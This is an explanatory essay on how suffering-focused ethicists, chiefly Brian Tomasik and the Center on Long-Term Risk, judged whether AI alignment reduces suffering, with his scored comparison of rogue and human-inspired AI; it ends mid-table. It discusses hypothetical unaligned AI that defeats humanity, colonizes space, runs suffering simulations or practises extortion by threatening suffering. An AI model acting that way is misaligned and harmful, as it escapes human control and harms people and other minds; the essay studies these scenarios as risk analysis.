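# How suffering-focused researchers changed their minds about supporting AI alignment

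## Suffering-focused ethics and the question of whether to support AI alignment

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that gives primary or particular weight to preventing suffering. Most of these views allow that other things, such as happiness or knowledge, also matter. AI alignment is the work of making advanced AI pursue what its developers, or humanity in general, want. Since the mid-2000s, a small number of researchers have asked whether someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering should support that work. They have disagreed with one another, and have quite often changed their minds about what they had written a few years earlier.

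The usual case for alignment rests on the danger of unaligned AI, meaning AI that gains power while pursuing goals nobody intended. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which uses up people, planets and eventually galaxies to make them. Most people would consider that a catastrophe, but paperclips do not suffer. A universe full of them has no torture or factory farms, while a universe run on human values could contain almost anything, including suffering. Judged by suffering alone, an AI that serves human values is not obviously better than one that kills everybody.

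Brian Tomasik raised roughly this question in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay he wrote mostly in May 2014, and answered "Not necessarily". A machine that defeated humanity would still need robot workers, virtual scientists and experiments, and some of these might be minds. Tomasik also worried about suffering subroutines, parts of a larger computation that might themselves suffer. An unaligned AI would probably have less empathy than humans do, and so less reason to avoid creating them. On the other hand, fulfilling human values may require endless conscious simulations, whereas finished paperclips are inert. Nobody has built such machines, and Tomasik presented these claims as guesses.

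### What the terms mean

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) described four views that lead people to focus on suffering. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they focus on whoever is worst off. Others hold that making existing people happy matters more than making new happy people, because someone who never exists loses nothing, while someone who exists in misery is harmed. Some people have the intuition that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture. Finally, some Buddhist and Epicurean thinkers treat happiness as simply the absence of suffering, so that pleasure is valuable only because it quiets craving.

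Classical utilitarianism holds that 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad, so a classical utilitarian could accept an enormous amount of misery in exchange for an even larger amount of joy. People with suffering-focused views mostly resist that trade. But not all of these views imply indifference to human extinction. As Sotala and Gloor pointed out, a person can see no great value in creating new happy people and still object strongly to the death of everyone now alive.

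Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, uses the related term "downside-focused" for views that, in practice, put preventing very bad futures ahead of creating very good ones. Because the definition concerns priorities in practice, a person can meet it partly through ethics and partly through pessimism about what the future will be like or what anyone can do about it.

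All of the researchers discussed here are also longtermists, meaning they hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz wrote that if most of the good or bad that will ever happen lies in the billions of years to come, altruists should plausibly try to improve those years. They added that this does not by itself make preventing extinction a good idea, since a future with humanity in it might be better or worse than one without. Sotala and Gloor cited published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

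That possibility is what researchers call an s-risk, short for suffering risk. In Sotala and Gloor's definition, it is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. The definition does not require the future to be bad overall. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of an event that would create 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy, and plenty of people would call that future a triumph. It is still an s-risk. (The 2016 text uses a slightly different yardstick from the 2017 paper: it counts suffering as astronomical by comparison with the future suffering we could expect to influence, and not by comparison with Earth's past. The 2017 version is easier to apply.)

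Older writings use "friendly AI", "AI control" or "controlled AI" for what writers now call alignment, and "rogue AI", "uncontrolled AI" or "paperclipper" for unaligned AI.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one. They need separate names.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he kept revising until 2019, Tomasik (2011) estimated a probability of about 70% that space colonization by humans or their machines would increase total suffering. This estimate ignores any happiness colonization would create and anything suffering reducers might gain by compromising with people who want to settle space. His main reason was that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilization that captured much more could run vastly more computation, which would increase total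 suffering unless suffering were exceedingly rare in those computations. The remaining 30% reflects his doubt, since colonizers might, for example, find suffering elsewhere and relieve it.

The colonization question matters most for efforts to prevent extinction in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk compared such efforts to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures, a few of which are utopias and others of which contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether the tickets are worth having depends on your exchange rate, meaning how much happiness you think it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. The more happiness you think it takes, the less you will want to support these efforts.

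The comparison question is narrower. If a powerful AI does take charge of the future, would an aligned one or an unaligned one cause more suffering? Even if space colonization is bad, an unaligned AI that wipes out humanity is not necessarily the lesser evil, because it would probably colonize space too. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, noted that expansion into space is an attractive subgoal for almost any powerful optimizer, since it brings control over the most resources. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would expand to get more metal, most of which is not on Earth.

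Donors and researchers choosing a career face the marginal question of whether a little more alignment work, given what others are already doing, would reduce expected suffering. Someone could be confident that full alignment is better than no alignment and still hesitate, because extra work does not simply replace no alignment with full alignment. It might speed up AI development as a side effect, which Gloor warned against in the same paper. It might also lead to a near miss, an AI whose goals come close to human values but are wrong in a way that causes great suffering. Even if extra alignment work does reduce suffering, some other project might reduce it more and so deserve funding first.

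### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how the answers can differ. Suppose there are three possible futures. In the first, a disaster unrelated to AI ends civilization before anyone leaves Earth, and so little suffering follows that we can treat it as zero. In the second, an aligned AI colonizes space, resulting in 60 units of suffering. In the third, an unaligned AI colonizes space, resulting in 100 units. Expected suffering is the sum of each future's suffering multiplied by its probability.

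| What happens | No colonization | Aligned AI | Unaligned AI | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 40% | 40% | 64.0 |
| Somebody prevents a non-AI extinction | 19% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 64.8 |
| Alignment work makes one future in a hundred aligned instead of unaligned | 20% | 41% | 39% | 63.6 |
| The same alignment work also hastens AI | 19% | 41.5% | 39.5% | 64.4 |

In this example, both kinds of colonization involve more suffering than no colonization, and a project that only makes civilization more likely to survive, such as asteroid deflection, raises expected suffering from 64.0 to 64.8. Alignment work lowers it to 63.6. Someone who accepted these numbers and cared only about suffering would therefore fund the alignment project but not the asteroid project.

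The reason is easy to see in symbols. Call the suffering under aligned AI *A* and the suffering under unaligned AI *U*. Work that moves a probability *p* from the unaligned future to the aligned one changes expected suffering by

*p* × (*A* − *U*),

which in the table is 0.01 × (60 − 100) = −0.4. The suffering in the future without colonization does not appear in the formula at all. However dreadful colonization may be, it happens either way in the futures that this work affects.

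If the unaligned AI instead kills everybody, makes its paperclips only from material on Earth, and creates no minds, then *U* is zero, the starting point is 24.0, and the same alignment work raises expected suffering to 24.6. This is the intuition behind the puzzle at the start. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on an unaligned AI that stays on Earth or never builds anything that can suffer.

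The last row of the table shows how the comparison question and the marginal one can have different answers. The aligned future still contains less suffering than the unaligned one, 60 compared with 100. But alignment work might also bring powerful AI forward, leaving less time for some other disaster to strike first. If that moves one percentage point of probability from the no-colonization future to the other two, split evenly, the extra colonization raises expected suffering by 0.8, while the better alignment lowers it by only 0.4. On these numbers, the work increases expected suffering by 0.4 overall.

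Tomasik's sums in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* have a similar shape, although Tomasik was using them to think about aliens. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that colonization guided by human values would be worth −0.5, while colonization by aliens, or by uncompassionate forces from Earth, would be worth −1. Let *Q* be the probability that such forces win control of Earth's expansion. Unaligned AI is one of them, and competition that grinds down humane values is another. Colonization from Earth is then worth

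−1 × *Q* − 0.5 × (1 − *Q*),

or −0.75 if *Q* is one half. If Earth stays home, aliens might colonize the same region instead with probability *P*, at a value of −*P*. So Earth's expansion reduces suffering only if *P* is above 0.75, and Tomasik found it hard to be that confident that aliens would come.

His calculation stops at the colonization question, but it can be extended to alignment. Reducing *Q* from 0.50 to 0.49 improves the value of Earth's colonization from −0.750 to −0.745. So in a model where colonization from Earth probably makes things worse, making human values more likely to guide the process still makes things better. This isn't evidence for alignment, because the −0.5 was a supposition. The model assumes an answer to the comparison question of whether a future guided by human values would contain less suffering.

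### The people and organisations

Tomasik, an American researcher born in 1987, worked as a software engineer at Microsoft and co-founded the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) in 2013, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor both wrote for FRI, whose parent was the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). In March 2020 the organisation dropped both names and became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the FRI brand had come to seem "confusing and grandiose", and that it kept "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with charity or near-term activism. Essays from the FRI years now carry CLR's name. Tomasik advises both CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate group that Tobias Baumann founded with Magnus Vinding, who wrote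 *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). The alignment organisation that comes up most often is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI).

None of these people concluded that suffering reducers should try to bring about human extinction, and both Tomasik and CLR urged cooperation with people who want humanity to spread through space. Their verdicts on alignment, in order of date, run as follows:

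- 2006–2014: Tomasik starts following the Singularity Institute in 2006 and changes his mind about the value of its work over the next eight years.
- May 2014: Tomasik publishes rough estimates of the suffering that aligned and unaligned AI might cause, and leaves the comparison open.
- June 2016: Gloor, at FRI, recommends fail-safe measures, meaning work to ensure that if alignment fails, the outcome contains less suffering than it otherwise would.
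- 2017: Sotala and Gloor conclude that general alignment research seems likely to reduce s-risks as well.
- 2018: Gloor judges alignment work probably good from a downside-focused perspective, and better still with certain precautions.
- 2020: FRI becomes CLR, with a research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI.
- From 2020: researchers at the Center for Reducing Suffering argue that alignment is not enough.
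- 2026: the Center on Long-Term Risk gives its goal as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI, and much of its recent work consists of studies of language models.

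## Brian Tomasik's changing verdict on the Singularity Institute, 2006 to 2014

Tomasik discovered the Singularity Institute in 2006, the year he started a website of essays under the pen name Alan Dawrst. The institute wanted to ensure that any superhuman AI would be friendly. Tomasik thought it neglected animals and paid too little attention to suffering, but he also thought its work plausibly did more good than harm. Over the next eight years he gave it money, then stopped, and worried publicly that the wider campaign against human extinction might be causing suffering on an astronomical scale. He later recommended the institute to other donors.

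From 2009 to 2013 he gave away $12,000 a year, the most that Microsoft, his employer, would match.

| Years | Where Tomasik's money went | His view of the institute's work at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Vegan Outreach, in small monthly donations | Plausibly beneficial, from 2006 |
| 2009 | The Singularity Institute, for one research topic | Plausibly beneficial |
| 2010–2011 | Vegan Outreach | Possibly harmful |
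| 2012 | Advertisements promoting vegetarianism, through Vegan Outreach | Doubtful about extinction-risk work in general |
| 2013 | Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities | "At least not very negative" |
| 2014 | Mostly his own research, with small gifts to Animal Ethics | Probably beneficial |

Most of what we know about Tomasik's reasons comes from a retrospective account he wrote in 2014, which may make his thinking seem tidier than it was at the time. We can check that account against a 2008 interview and some forum posts from 2011 to 2013.

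### From an earmarked gift to withdrawal

The Hoover Hog published the interview, *Worlds of Suffering*, in 2008, about a year before Tomasik's gift. Speaking as Dawrst, he said he tried to multiply probabilities by stakes and accept the result. He put the chance that insects can suffer at about 20%, but thought even one in a million would be enough to matter. At those odds, with 10^18 insects alive, the expected number of suffering insects would still be about a hundred times the number of humans. Similar reasoning, Pascal's wager, had led him from atheism to Christianity, and he called his beliefs "highly volatile".

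Tomasik was cautious about AI. He told The Hoover Hog that he wasn't sure a computer simulation could be conscious, but that if it could, somebody might build a simulated hell. He also thought that some people who looked forward to the Singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, were drawn to it for comfort, as others are to religion. More unusually, he worried that physicists might one day create new universes in a laboratory. He expected such universes to contain more suffering than happiness, because most animals are small and die young. He returned to this worry later when he compared different kinds of AI.

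Tomasik earmarked his 2009 gift to the institute for a topic "more focused on suffering than what SIAI counterfactually would have done". This was a judgment about one project, and a donor could make such a gift with no idea whether friendly AI was good, provided the money changed what the researchers worked on.

He then stopped because, he later said, "I became worried that SIAI's focus on extinction-risk reduction might be net harmful." He added that he wasn't sure whether a friendly AI would be better for reducing suffering than a paperclip maximizer.

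These are separate worries, and the one about extinction doesn't apply very well to the Singularity Institute. The disaster the institute most wanted to prevent was an AI takeover, which would probably lead to space colonization anyway. Any objection Tomasik made to the institute's main work would therefore have to rest mostly on the comparison between friendly AI and paperclippers, where he had no settled opinion.

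In 2010 and 2011 Tomasik gave to Vegan Outreach again. He found it motivating to spare animals from factory farms, but he thought the main benefit was spreading the idea that animal suffering matters, which he hoped would eventually help wild animals too.

### First drafts of a pessimistic future

Around this time Tomasik was writing on Felicifia, a discussion forum for utilitarians. In December 2011 Robert Wiblin, an early member of the effective altruism movement, asked for examples of futures containing a lot of suffering. Tomasik replied that humans might spread wild animals to other planets, and that human descendants might simulate history, including death camps, or simulate trillions of simple learning agents to find out what kinds of minds are possible. Carl Shulman, who studied extinction risks, contributed the idea of suffering subroutines. Tomasik said these scenarios would help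 people imagine what could go wrong, but didn't say they were the most likely futures. The sketches grew into *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*.

A year later he added a gloomier introduction. He wrote that even if humanity survived, it would most likely lose control of the future through competition, and whatever won might fight wars or run conscious simulations. Preventing an asteroid strike would therefore mainly raise the chance of a future that nobody had chosen.

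Tomasik wasn't convinced that this made friendly AI attractive, even though its purpose is to keep human values in charge. An unfriendly AI might simulate nature to learn some science, but humans might also do it because they find nature beautiful or want to re-create their ancestors. "Simulating paperclips doesn't hurt anyone, but simulating cavemen (and cavemen prey) does," he wrote. He preferred to work on changing human values, so that if people shaped a powerful AI, it would show more concern for wild animals and artificial minds.

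Shulman posted a long rebuttal on 8 December 2012. Tomasik replied the same day that most of it made no difference to someone with his values. He would want thousands of years of happy life in exchange for one minute of burning at the stake, and even two thousand years is about a billion minutes. He would presumably accept a lower ratio for milder pain. Tomasik expected the future's pleasure and suffering to be within a few orders of magnitude of each other, so by his standards there would be far too little happiness to outweigh the suffering. He did concede that Shulman had made him more confident the future would be good by the standards of people who mind suffering less.

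### The button and the nuclear-winter sum

By March 2013 Tomasik had written another essay for Felicifia, about how people who put reducing suffering first should regard their friends who want to colonize space. Several of its passages reappear almost word for word in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, which he signed.

Tomasik began by imagining a button that would stop humanity's descendants from colonizing the galaxy. He would press it if he had to choose right away. He put the chance that colonization would be bad overall at about 70%, because somebody would probably use some of the available computing power to simulate suffering or torture. The other 30% included scenarios in which humanity's descendants stopped cruelty by alien civilizations, or a discovery in physics allowed people to prevent suffering on a huge scale.

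Although Tomasik thought space colonization would be bad, he didn't think he should oppose people working to prevent extinction. In practice, they try to prevent wars, pandemics and other disasters, most of which would leave survivors. He feared that the survivors would be more frightened and tribal than we are, and that if their descendants colonized space, the result could be much worse than if a kinder civilization did it. He thought the worst futures could be orders of magnitude worse than the typical bad one, so work that made a brutal form of colonization less likely could reduce suffering even if it barely changed whether colonization happened. Brauner and Grosse-Holz later made a similar argument about disasters that fall short of extinction.

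Tomasik illustrated this with nuclear winter. He gave bad colonization a value of −1 and good colonization a value of +1. With a 70% chance of the bad kind, colonization was worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. These values assume that a good outcome would be as good as a bad one would be bad.

He then guessed that nuclear winter had a 0.004 chance of stopping technology for good. For each such case there would be about 40 nuclear disasters that did great damage without ending technological progress, which gives 0.004 × 40 = 0.16. He guessed that avoiding one of these would make the future 5% less barbaric, and that the chance of colonization was 0.2. Preventing the whole danger would therefore be worth

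(−0.4)(0.004) + (0.16 × 5%)(0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0.

The first term is the harm of allowing more colonization, and the second is the benefit of making colonization less barbaric. Tomasik admitted that he had "rigged the numbers to come out this way", though he considered them plausible. An exact zero is a good way of showing that the sign could go either way. It also means that changing almost any of the guesses changes the answer:

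| Assumption | Harm | Benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik's numbers | −0.0016 | +0.0016 | 0 |
| The chance of colonization is 50%, not 20% | −0.0016 | +0.0040 | +0.0024 |
| Avoiding a disaster makes the future 1% less barbaric, not 5% | −0.0016 | +0.00032 | −0.00128 |
| An averted standstill leads to colonization only 20% of the time | −0.00032 | +0.0016 | +0.00128 |

In the second row, a higher chance of colonization makes preventing nuclear war more worthwhile, even though Tomasik counts colonization as bad. A higher chance increases the benefit from his civilizing effect, but the harm stays the same because he left the chance of colonization out of that term. He treated every averted standstill as certain to lead to colonization, even though he gave civilization in general only a one-in-five chance of colonizing.

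The last row applies the 20% to both terms, which makes the total positive. The chance of colonization then affects the size of the total but not its sign. The sign depends on how much kinder the future would be without a nuclear disaster, and the break-even point is 1%, well below Tomasik's guess of 5%. So this more consistent version of his sum supports his conclusion better than the one he published, provided the 5% is roughly right.

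### How good was the 5%?

Tomasik thought 5% was reasonable, or even conservative, once we count the worst possibilities. Suppose a nuclear war had a 5% chance of doubling future suffering, from −1 to −2. That alone would make the future 5% worse on average. A 0.5% chance of a future at −11 would have the same effect.

Tomasik's evidence was that past societies, which were poorer, more diseased and more chaotic, were also crueller. He pointed to the forces that the psychologist Steven Pinker credits with reducing violence, such as trade, literacy and stable government, and noted that most large disasters would set them back. He acknowledged that it was a jump from this to what a civilization would do with its simulations centuries later. He also conceded that hardship can make people more sensitive to the pain of others. Many of the suffering-focused people he knew had been through severe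 trauma or depression, and he didn't think this was a coincidence. Still, he guessed that people struggling to save themselves would have little time for moral reflection.

A more serious difficulty is that kindness only helps if kind people remain in control. If competition between machines decides what happens, it may not matter much how humane their builders were. Preventing that would probably require a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single agent or government strong enough to keep competition in check. Tomasik thought the chance of a singleton might be above 25% if humanity survived, and concluded that society's values remained important.

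He didn't include this figure in his calculation. If humane values make a difference in only a quarter of futures, the benefit falls from 0.0016 to 0.0004, and his total drops from zero to −0.0012. The corrected break-even point rises from 1% to 4%, uncomfortably close to his 5% estimate, which was more or less a guess.

The argument also works better for some causes than others. Tomasik worried more about efforts to prevent nanotechnology disasters, because those efforts seemed to him less likely to make society kinder along the way. He set aside asteroids and physics disasters as too improbable to matter much, though he wondered whether that was still true per dollar spent.

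### Paperclippers and the retreat of March 2013

Tomasik thought the Singularity Institute, which had just become MIRI, might have had its biggest effect so far outside AI, by helping to create LessWrong, a website about rational thinking. LessWrong's members often promoted utilitarian ideas. He expected this to reduce suffering on the whole, unless it mainly led more people to work on preventing extinction.

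In the longer run, MIRI's effect would depend on AI, and he couldn't tell whether a paperclipper or a friendly AI would lead to more suffering. A paperclipper would have fewer moral restraints. It might run conscious simulations, use suffering subroutines, or practise extortion, for example by threatening to create suffering unless it got its way. But a sufficiently dumb paperclipper might turn the solar system into paperclips without simulating any minds or creating any universes, whereas a friendly AI would leave a living civilization that could still go wrong later. A smart paperclipper, however, would have reason to create laboratory universes too, because they would contain more paperclips.

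So the comparison depended partly on whether the dumb or the smart kind was more likely, and Tomasik didn't know. He also pointed out that whatever replaced us might be a by-product of many interacting systems rather than a single agent. He concluded that MIRI's work was "at least not very negative in expectation".

Near the end of the essay he wondered whether his hopes for the result had biased him, since many of the people he was judging were his friends. On 18 March 2013 he added a section on the advantages of staying allied with them. The next day he added a note at the top saying that further reading had left him less convinced. He was now more worried that people working to reduce extinction risk "may indeed be causing astronomical amounts of net suffering in expectation".

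He didn't say what he had read or which step had failed. The note also concerned the extinction-risk community in general, so we can infer little from it about whether he had changed his mind on paperclippers. On 24 March, in the other Felicifia thread, he estimated a chance of about 75% that space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduced. On 6 April, in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, Tomasik (2013) described "mixed feelings" about efforts to prevent extinction. He argued that even if those efforts were good, spreading the right values would probably achieve more, because fewer people were working on it and values seemed easier to change than the odds of human survival.

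That argument is safer for someone in his position, because he can conclude that values are the better investment without knowing whether preventing extinction is good or bad. It also fits how he had used his money since 2010.

### The longer essay on future suffering

The final version of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* shows where Tomasik's opinions settled. The 75% went back to about 70%, counting suffering alone.

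That restriction matters more than the five percentage points. Tomasik once asked several people how likely human colonization of space was to "cause net suffering", meaning more suffering than it prevented. Pablo Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, answered 1% because he thought the question was whether suffering would outweigh happiness. He put the chance that suffering would increase at 99%, higher than Tomasik's own estimate, but later disowned both numbers. Tomasik put the chance that suffering would outweigh happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them, slightly below 50%. So a person could agree with his 70% estimate and still want humans to colonize space.

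To reach the 70%, Tomasik considered ways colonization might reduce suffering and looked for a counterpart to each that would increase it. The philosopher David Pearce had imagined "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. But nobody has found such animals, and any that exist may be more like bacteria than deer, whereas humans could bring Earth's animals to planets that have none. Humans might persuade aliens to stop any cruel simulations they are running, but our descendants might run their own. Tomasik thought those would be more likely to contain minds capable of suffering, because people tend to simulate creatures like themselves. His calculation about alien colonizers also gave colonization little support, because even if a rogue AI caused no suffering, expansion from Earth would reduce suffering only if the chance of aliens coming instead was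 above 50%.

A common reply to this kind of pessimism is that humanity should survive for the sake of option value. We know very little now, and extinction would remove the choice of whether to spread through space. If humanity survives, our descendants can go ahead if they find that it would reduce suffering, or stop if they find that it is a mistake.

Tomasik answered that the argument assumes our descendants will do the right thing. He thought most people, if suddenly given enormous computing power, would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. An option is valuable to you only if the person holding it wants roughly what you want. This seems right, but future people might still care somewhat about suffering and learn better ways to prevent it, so the option would keep some value.

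Tomasik later softened his conclusion. In March 2013 he warned that waiting for more research was dangerous, because within a few decades it might be too late to reduce people's enthusiasm for a technological future. In a later essay he wrote that waiting and learning more was plausibly efficient, in the economist's sense that the winners would gain enough to compensate the losers, and suggested that suffering reducers might receive concessions in return.

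Tomasik's view of paperclippers also changed. In March 2013 he had written that it wasn't obvious whether they were better or worse than a friendly AI. In the later essay he dismissed the dumb paperclipper almost entirely, arguing that a machine without general intelligence would have trouble wiping out humanity, so civilization would survive it as it does other disasters. He thought a machine with general intelligence would spread beyond the solar system, and that some of its workers and experimental subjects might be conscious.

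This removes most or all of the best argument in the Felicifia essay for preferring the paperclipper. A highly intelligent AI can have a small, easily satisfied goal, so it might defeat us and then do very little. Tomasik didn't consider that case, but he thought some paperclippers might cause much more suffering than a friendly AI and others less, especially those that try to minimize something. For instance, an AI built to minimize cancer might decide that the surest method is to kill everything that could get it.

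### The endorsement of 2014

In his 2014 account of his donations, Tomasik wrote that his opinion on whether MIRI was net positive or net negative had gone "back and forth". He now thought its work was probably beneficial, because making AI friendly "has the potential to benefit all value systems at once through positive-sum compromise". He rated its overall impact "very positive with high variance".

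Tomasik was thinking partly of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He saw it as a step towards a fair compromise between different moralities. He also valued MIRI's research on considerations that could help suffering reducers, but he warned that some of the ethics MIRI promoted worked against them.

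Tomasik did not view all work to prevent extinction this favorably. He was less sure about the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, because its work on risks other than AI might or might not be harmful. Encouraging space colonization seemed quite harmful to him, and helping civilization recover after a disaster seemed even worse. His view on recovery is at least consistent with his 2013 reasoning, since a civilization that recovered might go on to colonize space with the brutal values he feared. He thought people who wanted less suffering and people who wanted more happiness were more likely to agree about AI than about any other risk.

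Tomasik also did not plan to give MIRI much of his own money. He had left Microsoft in 2013 and intended to put most of his resources into research at the Foundational Research Institute, because he was no longer sure whether many conventional ways of reducing suffering did more good than harm. He had recommended MIRI without settling the question that had troubled him in 2010. Under "unclear effects" he still wrote, "Not obvious whether friendly AI is better or worse than paperclip maximization."

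## Tomasik's 2014 estimate of suffering under human-inspired and rogue AI

Tomasik's most detailed attempt to compare friendly AI with a paperclipper is in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He listed the main ways a "rogue AI" (an unaligned one) and a "human-inspired AI" might each cause suffering, and scored each item in arbitrary units. He used "human-inspired AI" to mean, roughly, one that stays under human control and pursues what people want. He called the scores "made-up" and did not add them up, so the totals in the last row are sums of his entries.

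| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines in robot workers, virtual scientists and the AI itself | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behaviour that humans would consider crazy | −10 | – |
| Wild animals that environmentalists insist on preserving | – | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | – | −3 |
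| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
| Unknown physics that allows a bigger universe | −100 | −70 |
| Ways of reducing suffering that nobody can yet imagine | – | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Both columns describe futures in which AI has spread far beyond Earth, so they compare only aligned and unaligned AI, not colonizing space and staying on Earth. In this estimate, human-inspired AI causes 18.2 more units of suffering than rogue AI, or about 9% more. With these totals, the formula *p* × (*A* − *U*) implies that alignment work that moves one percentage point of probability from the rogue future to the human-inspired one would add about 0.18 units of suffering.

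In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik supposed for the sake of argument that colonization guided by human values would be half as bad as colonization by uncompassionate forces. But when he considered the possibilities one at a time, colonization guided by human values came out no better.

### Workers and experiments

An AI that took over a galaxy would need many robots to help it. Tomasik thought that robots that navigated and avoided danger with algorithms similar to those in animals might feel something like stress or fear. Their designer could remove the fear of injury, but a robot that lost its head might still be distressed that it could no longer serve its master. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) applied a very broad standard of consciousness, under which even today's automated stock trading might be somewhat conscious.

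Even so, Tomasik gave the rogue AI only −20 for subroutines. Elsewhere in the essay, he gave a reason to expect a low number, arguing that making paperclips would be monotonous. Setting up a factory on a strange planet takes intelligence, but running it might take only a few clever supervisors and simple machines that do the same thing forever, with no hunger or predators and few accidents.

Tomasik's estimate for the human-inspired AI is −30, even though he expected human empathy to lead to gentler algorithms. He thought human values are more complicated than paperclip production and so might need more sentient helpers. They also need constant upkeep, unlike finished paperclips. This difference depends heavily on using paperclips as the example, and Tomasik admitted that some unaligned AIs would also have goals that need constant computation.

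Empathy matters more in the row for experiments. A rogue AI would want to understand complicated things such as brains and ecosystems, and it would have no reason to give its subjects the digital equivalent of anaesthetic. Tomasik doubted that an AI built from scratch would have much empathy, because some of the sources of human empathy, such as raising children, would not apply to it. He gave the human-inspired AI −60 instead of −80 by analogy with human efforts to reduce pain in animal experiments. Even that reduction of a quarter may be too generous, since humans also run factory farms.

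Both numbers are high because of computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. If brains and ecosystems are like this, an AI may need a great many detailed simulations to predict them.

Later in the essay, Tomasik gave a reason to doubt this. Simulating a planet exactly would probably take a computer larger than the planet, so even a superintelligence would have to use rough models for most purposes, which might mean fewer minds in its experiments. But he suggested that it could model the rocks and weather crudely and still model living things, the parts most likely to suffer, in detail.

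Tomasik put a question mark after the −10 for extreme behaviour. He imagined an AI spending all its resources on physics research to find out whether some button would satisfy its goal astronomically better than anything else. He thought most such projects would be fairly harmless, but a few might involve huge numbers of painful simulations. He conceded that humans might run extreme computations too, and that theirs might contain more suffering because people are more interested in minds like their own, but he gave humans no entry for extreme behaviour.

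### What people would choose to simulate

The largest difference between the columns is the −100 for simulations that people would run because they value them. Tomasik's examples were violent video games with conscious monsters, and a simulated party where spiders on the ceiling eat insects that nobody at the party cares about. He did not expect most such simulations to contain intense suffering. The number is large because there might be so many simulations that even a small proportion of horrible ones would add up.

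An AI with random goals would probably have less interest in conscious simulations, while people designing a human future would want it to be interesting. Yudkowsky developed Fun Theory partly to avoid boring, repetitive futures, and Tomasik pointed out that more novelty might well mean vastly more sentience. Much of what makes a human future attractive to most people therefore counts against it when the aim is to reduce suffering.

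It isn't clear that such simulations would have to include suffering. A civilization able to simulate a party could leave out the insects, and its game designers could make monsters that scream convincingly without feeling anything. Whether they would do so depends on how much they cared about small or artificial minds, and perhaps on whether conscious monsters took fewer resources to make or were more fun. Tomasik's earlier work aimed to spread concern for such minds, and its success could bring the −100 closer to zero without changing the AI's design.

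Tomasik assigned another −15 to sadism. He wrote that humans are "not only more empathetic but also more sadistic than most AIs". A paperclipper might hurt somebody to learn something, but it would take no pleasure in it. Human sadism is also one reason he preferred the term "controlled AI" to "friendly AI". Evil people could control an AI, and solving the technical problem of control makes that outcome more likely, along with better ones.

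The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* separates "agential" risks, in which powerful beings cause harm on purpose, from "incidental" ones, in which harm is a side effect of some large project. In Tomasik's estimate, only the 15 units for sadists are clearly agential. The rogue AI column has no such entry, even though Tomasik had worried in March 2013 that a paperclipper might use extortion. This omission makes the rogue AI look better than he had reason to think it was.

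Tomasik gave tiny values to the two entries for nature, −0.2 for environmentalists who insist on preserving wild animals on Earth and elsewhere, and −3 for those who simulate nature on computers. He did not explain these values, but they fit his view that life on planets uses very little of the energy available to an advanced civilization.

### New physics and unknown remedies

Tomasik's largest entry for the rogue AI is −100 "in expectation", for the chance that it would find a way to make the multiverse bigger or longer-lasting, or to fit vastly more computation into it. This may be impossible, and the figure combines a presumably small probability with the enormous amount of suffering that would result if it happened. The entry extends his older worry that a smart paperclipper would create laboratory universes, some of which might contain suffering.

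Tomasik gave the human-inspired AI −70. People would probably like more universes too, but some might object if the new ones repeated the Holocaust. How much this objection would matter depends on who is in charge. He warned in a footnote to his later *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions* that classical utilitarians might try to create as many universes as possible for the sake of the happiness in them.

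The +50 is the only positive number for either AI. It stands for ways of reducing suffering that nobody can imagine yet. Humans might discover and use them, while a rogue AI would have no interest in them. Tomasik warned that humans might respond to some discoveries worse than a rogue AI would, for example by creating more animal-like minds. He gave no reason for choosing 50 instead of 5 or 500.

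### How easily the order changes

The human-inspired AI gains 110 units over the rogue AI from experiments, extreme behaviour, physics and unknown remedies. It loses 128.2 from everything else, and 100 of those come from the simulations that people value. Modest changes are enough to reverse the result:

| Change to Tomasik's scores | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI | Which causes less suffering |
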